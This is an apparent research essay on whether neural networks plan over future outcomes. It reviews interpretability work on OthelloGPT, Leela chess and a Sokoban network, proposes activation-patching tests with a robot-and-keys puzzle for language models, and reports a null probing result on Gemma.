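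These models therefore represent a state that their text never describes, which goes beyond the rhyme results. But they represent the present state, not a future one. Predicting legal moves in Othello requires the current board, so editing that representation should change the predictions whether or not the model looks ahead. Looking ahead would also not have helped OthelloGPT in the standard version of the experiment, because the games consist of random legal moves, and moves that lead to good positions are not favored.

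Later work found that the board representation is fragile, especially where different boards allow the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues explain why, distinguishing between preparing for later outputs and representing later states. They trained their own OthelloGPT and divided each board's squares into those that affect which moves are legal next and those that do not. Probes read the first group more accurately, and the difference grew in deeper layers.

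They then retrained the model along exactly the same course and measured how much three parts of the training signal contributed to the representation of each group. The direct part comes from the error on the next move, and the pre-caching part comes from later moves. The third part, which they call *circuit sharing*, arises because the model applies the same weights at every position, so a method it learns at positions where a square matters also runs at positions where it doesn't. Positive numbers in the table mean a signal pushed the model toward its final representation, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

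| Training signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct signal clearly helps only with squares that matter for the next move. The other squares still receive some support, partly because they will matter later, so the model represents them less well but better than chance. The model prepares for the future in the sense that it records a piece's current position because a later prediction will depend on it. Neither the probes nor the training signals in this experiment show that it also represents the board as it will be three moves later.

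Chess records offer a better chance of finding such a representation, because strong players choose moves for their consequences and look-ahead could help a model predict those moves. The model's estimate of the player's skill complicates the test. Suppose the model represents a winning line that starts with a sacrifice, but also represents the player as a beginner who would miss it. The best prediction is then a different move. A weak predicted move would therefore be no evidence that look-ahead was absent, since the model would have used look-ahead to predict the player's mistake.

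In *Unlocking the Future*, Men and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find a general language model's decisions in its activations before it wrote them. The model had to solve puzzles by rearranging stacks of blocks. A decision such as "put the red block on the blue one" is an action. As with the decoded rook move in chess, finding the action early does not show whether the model also represents the resulting stack, or whether that representation affects which block it moves first.

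## Tests for planning over outcomes in a language model

The game studies found six features that researchers could also look for in a language model. Most of these features do not distinguish planning over outcomes from planning a rhyme, because a planned rhyme also has them or could easily have them.

| Feature | In the games | In a planned rhyme | Version that would point to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
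| Future actions tied to places or states | The rook's move on h4, pushes on the squares of the board | "Rabbit" tied to the end of the line | An action tied to a place in the world the text describes |
| A transition model | Kernels that move a box one square in the direction of a push | Only that words follow words | A rule for how an action changes the described world |
| Later steps affect the present choice | The rook's move supports the knight's | "Rabbit" leads to "like" | The choice changes with the result, though the later words stay the same |
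| Competition between alternatives | Routes for a box suppress each other | "Rabbit" and "habit" are both active | The winner depends on where each option leads |
| Revision when the way is blocked | A path retreats from a wall | "Habit" takes over when "rabbit" is suppressed | The obstacle is a fact about the world |
| Gains from extra computation | Thinking steps raise the solve rate | Possible, since a good rhyme takes work to find | None |

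The first row is easy to misread because the planned word did have a position, but only in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" at the line break for use at the end of the line.

Evidence from revision also needs careful interpretation. Suppose the prompt for the tenant's letter about the boiler adds that the landlord has ignored two threats of legal action, and the model leaves out a third. It might do so because it represents how the landlord would respond, or simply because letters like this in its training data tend to change tone after two threats. We can't tell which from the finished letter.

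Planning over text requires every feature in the table except a transition model of something outside the text. The criteria that Nainani and colleagues use to detect planning refer only to later tokens. A planned rhyme can meet all of them, so meeting them does not show that a language model has such a transition model.

The obvious approach is to probe for later states directly. Jenner and colleagues first considered this for their chess project, and Jenner's post explains why they found it hard. A linear probe's success depends on how the experimenter encodes the future board. The network might represent only the most likely board, the probabilities of several boards, or a separate board for each possible move. The problem is worse in a language model because the world a text describes has no standard notation.

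An experimenter can instead test what the model's choice of word depends on, without assuming a format for the state. Write *w* for the model's later words, *s* for the present state and *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *w*) for the state the words lead to. The present word depends on *w* if the model plans over text, and on *s*′ if it plans over outcomes. The experimenter can distinguish the two by changing *w* while keeping *s*′ fixed, or by changing *s*′ while keeping *w* fixed.

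### Where output and outcome part in the games

The Sokoban network outputs only the agent's steps, and a box moves only when the agent steps into it. Yet editing the box channels changed the agent's action far more often than editing the channels that mark the agent's path. This suggests that the plan is mainly about what will happen to the boxes, and that the network computes the agent's steps from it. If the plan were a list of outputs, one would expect the agent channels to matter more.

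This inference goes beyond what Taufeeque and colleagues claim. Their explanation is that the agent channels matter only between pushes. Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the box channels might be a plan of outputs after all. During a push, the box and the agent move in the same direction, so "the box will go left" and "step left" amount to the same instruction.

These two readings predict different moves when the agent is not yet in position to push. Suppose it stands directly below a box that the network plans to push right. To reach the box's left side, the agent steps left and then up, and then it pushes right. If an experimenter changes the box's planned direction to "left", the agent should go round the other side, so its first step should be to the right. If the channel only represented "step left", the agent would step left. Scoring such cases separately would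 show which reading is correct. The weights are already evidence for the first reading, because a kernel turns a planned downward push into a plan for the agent on the square above the box.

In chess, Leela does not output the opponent's reply on the current turn. If Leela plans over outcomes, it should rely on the reply it expects. Cruz could decode the replies but found no significant direct effect from patching them.

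This is weak evidence against planning over outcomes, because the selected puzzles have obvious replies. The representation of the rook's move may also already take the capture into account, in which case patching g6 separately would add little. Leela's input always shows the board from the perspective of the player to move, so on White's turn the network may not be able to reuse the computations that would choose Black's reply. Jenner and colleagues noticed an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but they did not run an experiment to test this.

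The game evidence therefore favours the view that a network plans over outcomes when the outcome follows directly from the output, as with a pushed box, but it shows very little either way when the outcome depends on someone else's decision. Neither group of researchers makes this comparison, which matters for language models because their outcomes mostly depend on what other people do.

### One puzzle in two vocabularies

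An experimenter who wants to change the words without changing the result needs a small world with two sets of names for the same moves. Suppose a language model reads about a robot in a hall with two locked doors, one to the east and one to the west. An iron key in the room to the north opens the east door, and a brass key in the room to the south opens the west door. The robot can carry only one key. The prompt makes clear which door the robot has to use, and the model writes the robot's moves one at a time. The model should write "north, south, east" to leave by the east door and "south, north, west" to leave by the west door, so the first move depends on the third.

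In some runs, the prompt uses these compass words. In others, it gives the moves new names, such as "red" for north, "blue" for south, "green" for east and "gold" for west. The names change from puzzle to puzzle, so the model can't have learned a fixed translation.

The experiment copies a plan from one run to another. The source run uses compass words and should end with a move to the east. The receiving run uses colours and should end with a move to the west, so the model would normally begin with "blue". Just before the first move, the experimenter replaces the receiving run's representation of the later move with the source run's.

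Copying all the activations would also copy the compass vocabulary. The patch should therefore be limited to one direction *d*, of length 1, that separates plans ending in the east from plans ending in the west in other compass runs:

*h*′ = *h* + [(*h*ₛ − *h*) · *d*] *d*.

Here *h* is the activation in the receiving run and *h*ₛ is the activation in the source run. The edit changes only the component of *h* along *d*. The prompts used to find *d* should give different reasons for choosing the same door. In some, a treasure lies behind the east door, and in others, rubble blocks the west door. Otherwise *d* might represent the treasure's location, which is stated in the prompt, rather than a plan.

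If the model has no plan before the first move, the patch should have no effect, and the model should still write "blue". If the model represents a later *word*, the patch changes that word to "east", which isn't a move in this run, so the model should still mostly write "blue", though it might put "east" at the end by mistake. If the model represents the later move in a form that both vocabularies share, it should write "red" to fetch the iron key.

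As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the model begins with the move that suits the east door in 2% of runs without a patch, in 60% when both runs use the same vocabulary, and in 50% when the vocabularies differ. The share of the effect that survives the change of words is

(50 − 2) / (60 − 2) ≈ 0.83.

If the model switched in only 5% of runs across vocabularies, that would be expected if the plan were stored as a word. If the patch failed even within one vocabulary, the experimenter would not have found the plan, and the comparison could not show how it is stored.

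A failure to transfer across vocabularies would not rule out planning over outcomes. In *mOthello* (2024), models learned Othello from games written in several artificial languages, each with its own names for the moves. With ordinary training, the models did not develop a shared internal space. Anchor tokens, common to the languages, helped to align them, but even a shared space was not enough for learning in one language to carry over to another. A model might therefore plan over outcomes in both vocabularies but use a different internal code for each. The experimenter could check this by testing whether a probe for the robot's *present* position, trained on compass runs, also works on colour runs.

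A model could pass this test by planning only what its text will convey, rather than planning over outcomes. It might plan the meaning of a later sentence before its wording, just as a bilingual speaker can decide to mention the east door before choosing a language. An abstract representation of that meaning would be enough to pass the test.

### The same words with a different result

A second version of the puzzle tests for this by changing the rule in the prompt so that the iron key opens the west door and the brass key opens the east door. Each word in "north, south, east" means the same as before, but the sequence now leaves the robot in front of a locked door instead of getting it out.

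The receiving run should still end with a move west, but now the model would normally begin with "red", to fetch the iron key. If the experimenter patches in the same later move east, a model that uses the rule should switch to "blue". A model that has only learned to pair east with north should write "red" under both rules.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, proves a bound for probes that also applies here. If two matched worlds have different correct answers, a method that receives only information common to both must give the same answer in each. It can therefore be right in at most one, and its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. The same limit applies in the key puzzle to a mechanism that chooses the first move from the patched plan alone, without using the rule. The table gives idealised predictions for a patch that always works.

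| What determines the first move after the patch | Original keys | Swapped keys | Share that suits the east door |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiving run's own plan | Blue | Red | 0% |
| A fixed pairing of east with north | Red | Red | 50% |
| The later move and the rule about the keys | Red | Blue | 100% |

A real patch would work less reliably, so the two columns for the keys are more informative than the average. A fixed pairing should never cause a switch when the keys are swapped.

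A patch that merely disturbed the model could produce the result in the bottom row by making the model abandon whichever move it was about to write. To detect this, the experimenter can also patch in a later move to the west from another compass run. That move matches the receiving run's plan, so patching it in should change nothing.

Passing this control would be good evidence that the language model has a transition model, since it would have to combine a later move with the effect of each key. A sceptic could still argue that it represents only which sequences of words the puzzle accepts. This objection is hard to answer completely in a closed puzzle, because the words determine the state, just as a list of chess moves determines the final board.

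Adding an event that the model never writes would help. Suppose a guard watches the robot's first move and then bolts one of the doors, following a habit that the prompt describes. The model writes only the robot's moves. If patching the model's representation of which door is bolted, from west to east, makes it fetch the other key, its choice depends on something that will not appear in its text. No comparable experiment in chess has shown that changing Leela's representation of the opponent's reply changes its move.

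Language models are easier than Leela to test under changed rules. Cruz suggests examining how look-ahead carries over to versions of chess with slightly different rules. Leela's input has no place to state a new rule, so testers would have to retrain it, but they can state the rule in a language model's prompt.

### Predicting a planner and planning

Even a model that passes these tests might be representing someone else's plan. Language models learn by predicting what people write, and a model given the record of a game may predict the next move by working out the player's plan.

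A weak player's record can help to separate the good move under a represented plan from the move the player is likely to make. Suppose the prompt first shows ten puzzles in which the player always fetched the nearer key, whichever door it opened. In the next puzzle, the nearer key is also the right one. The experimenter then patches in a later move through the other door, which requires the farther key. Fetching the farther key is now the good move under the represented plan, but this player is still likely to fetch the nearer one.

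The patch should not change the output of a model that accurately continues the weak player's record. It should change the model's moves if the prompt contains a strong player's record or an instruction to get the robot out itself. To use invented numbers, the model might switch keys in 50% of runs after a strong player's record, 6% after a weak player's, and 46% when it has to solve the puzzle itself with the weak player's record still in the prompt. This pattern would suggest that the model can represent a good plan without acting on it when it is predicting the moves of a player who would not follow that plan.

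In the puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues, Leela computes a good move but plays another. A language model that computed a good move but wrote another would not necessarily have made a mistake.

Leela's policy was trained only to predict another system's search, yet the network came to use representations of later moves. A network can therefore look ahead even if it was trained only to predict a planner.

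Leela's predicted move becomes a choice when someone plays it, just as a language model's output does when a program carries it out. But Leela learned from play that always aimed to win, so it never had to represent whose goal a plan served. A language model learns from writers with many different goals and levels of skill, so a plan in its activations may belong to a character, a user or an opponent.

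A test with two boards could show whether a model's prediction depends on the outcomes of a player's move or on those of its own output. The prompt asks the model to predict the next move of a player called Ana, and adds that a robot on a second board, where the keys are swapped, will carry out whatever the model writes. Ana's situation is the same with or without the robot. If the prediction shifts toward the move that suits the second board, the model's choice depends on what its own output would cause. If the prediction does not shift, the model may still represent the second board but follow the instruction to predict accurately.

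Jenner told Filan that researchers could check whether chess models trained on written records of games use their internal representation of the board to plan. He was less confident that they do, because they have to reconstruct the position first and play considerably worse than Leela. The experimenter would also have to rely on an imperfect probe to read that representation.

### An experiment with routes through a graph

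Sion has tried something close to the first stage of these tests with Gemma-4-31B, an openly available language model. Sion gave the model the rules of a small graph in which two first actions, A and B, led along separate branches to different rewards, and it had to answer with one letter. In a preliminary check, it chose correctly on all 60 shorter graphs and 48 of 60 longer ones. Sion tested whether the model's activations just before the answer represented the branch it did *not* choose.

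Sion first chose to decode the last state of the unchosen branch, but in a pilot this was always the state with the lowest reward in the prompt, so a probe could find it without following any route. The main experiment instead used the second state along the branch. A probe succeeds on a pair of related graphs only if it is right on both, so guessing among six labels would succeed on 1/36 of the pairs, or 2.8%.

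On 293 pairs, the probe succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's answer. The probe therefore failed a criterion that Sion had fixed in advance. Later checks showed that the probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about what the model represented.

A better probe, which used the representation of each label from the point where the model had read it, reached 69% on development data. But the graph had only two states at that depth, one on each branch. A control that identified the chosen state and picked the other reached 82%, so the probe could have scored 69% without any separate information about the unchosen branch.

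Sion then designed matched graphs in which the unchosen branch split in two. One continuation led to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the paired graph swapped them. The prompt gave the differing rules after the labels, so the labels' representations were identical in both graphs and could not reveal the answer. The revised probe passed its checks on other information, including 75.6% accuracy for the continuation of the *chosen* branch. Its accuracy for the unchosen branch was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

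This null result is more informative than the first, though Sion classes it as exploratory, and it is only weak evidence against planning over outcomes. A model could represent only the results of the route it takes, as a network with look-ahead along a single line would. It might also have compared the branches earlier in the prompt, since the probe's query came only from the last position before the answer. In small transformers trained to find paths, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found information about correct routes that the model had not written, but those models had learned only that kind of task.

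Sion also planned a test, related to the two-vocabulary test, of whether a successful probe would still work when the states had new names. Sion never ran it because it required the first probe to meet its criterion, and the probe did not. Sion did not intervene on the activations either, so the study provides no evidence about whether a represented future affects the choice.

Its statistical correction would matter for the puzzle with the keys. Suppose two paired puzzles have opposite right answers, and a method with no information guesses but always gives opposite answers. It gets both right half the time, while two independent guesses would both be right only a quarter of the time. Sion's original rule assumed a quarter, and simulations of this kind produced a false positive every time under that rule. Sion changed it before collecting the data.

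### What does not carry over from the games

Leela receives the complete state of the board, including a separate map of the squares for each type of piece on each side. A language model has to infer the current state from a description that may be incomplete or wrong. An edit intended to change the model's plan may therefore change its representation of the current state, which can also change its next word.

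The chess researchers also knew which line to look for, because they had selected puzzles with one clear continuation. A letter to a landlord has no single best continuation, so researchers wouldn't know in advance which plan to look for. The robot puzzle does have a known solution, but a model that plans over outcomes in the puzzle might not do so when writing a letter, where the relevant states are much harder to predict.

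Leela has one fixed goal, winning, and Jenner writes in his post with colleagues that it could search without explicitly representing that goal. He considers it "quite unlikely" that Leela contains a general search procedure that could be given a different goal. A language model usually gets its goal from the prompt, so it has to represent something about that goal to pursue it. This complicates detecting a plan, but it also lets an experimenter change the goal and check whether the plan changes too.

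In Leela, the researchers could look for a plan at 64 positions, one for each square of the board. A language model has no token reserved for a particular part of a puzzle, such as the east door, and it could store a plan at any position before the present one. Ma and Rui found that even the place where a rhyme takes effect differs between models. An experimenter would have to find the relevant position and layer on one set of puzzles and measure the effect on another, because the best of several hundred locations will look impressive by chance.

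Jenner does recommend one technique from the chess work for other networks, using a weaker model to select the inputs. His team's results were noisy and the effects often small until they discarded the puzzles that a small network could solve. A small language model could similarly remove robot puzzles that simple associations solve, and help choose the altered versions for patching.

Success on such puzzles would still provide weaker evidence than the Sokoban analysis. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the most extensive explanations of a language model's behaviour are based on effects measured for particular prompts rather than on the weights. A patch that works in a hundred puzzles about keys would not show that the same mechanism operates when the model writes to a landlord.

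Jenner and colleagues write that their chess results allow no immediate conclusions about language models, and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. They present Leela as proof that complex algorithms can arise in a network that nobody trained to demonstrate them. In the post, Jenner calls the results "only mildly useful for AI safety". He told Filan that a general method for detecting internal planning would be valuable, and that similar work on language models would be much harder but probably closer to what matters. He hoped to see such work, but was "much less sure what that should look like".
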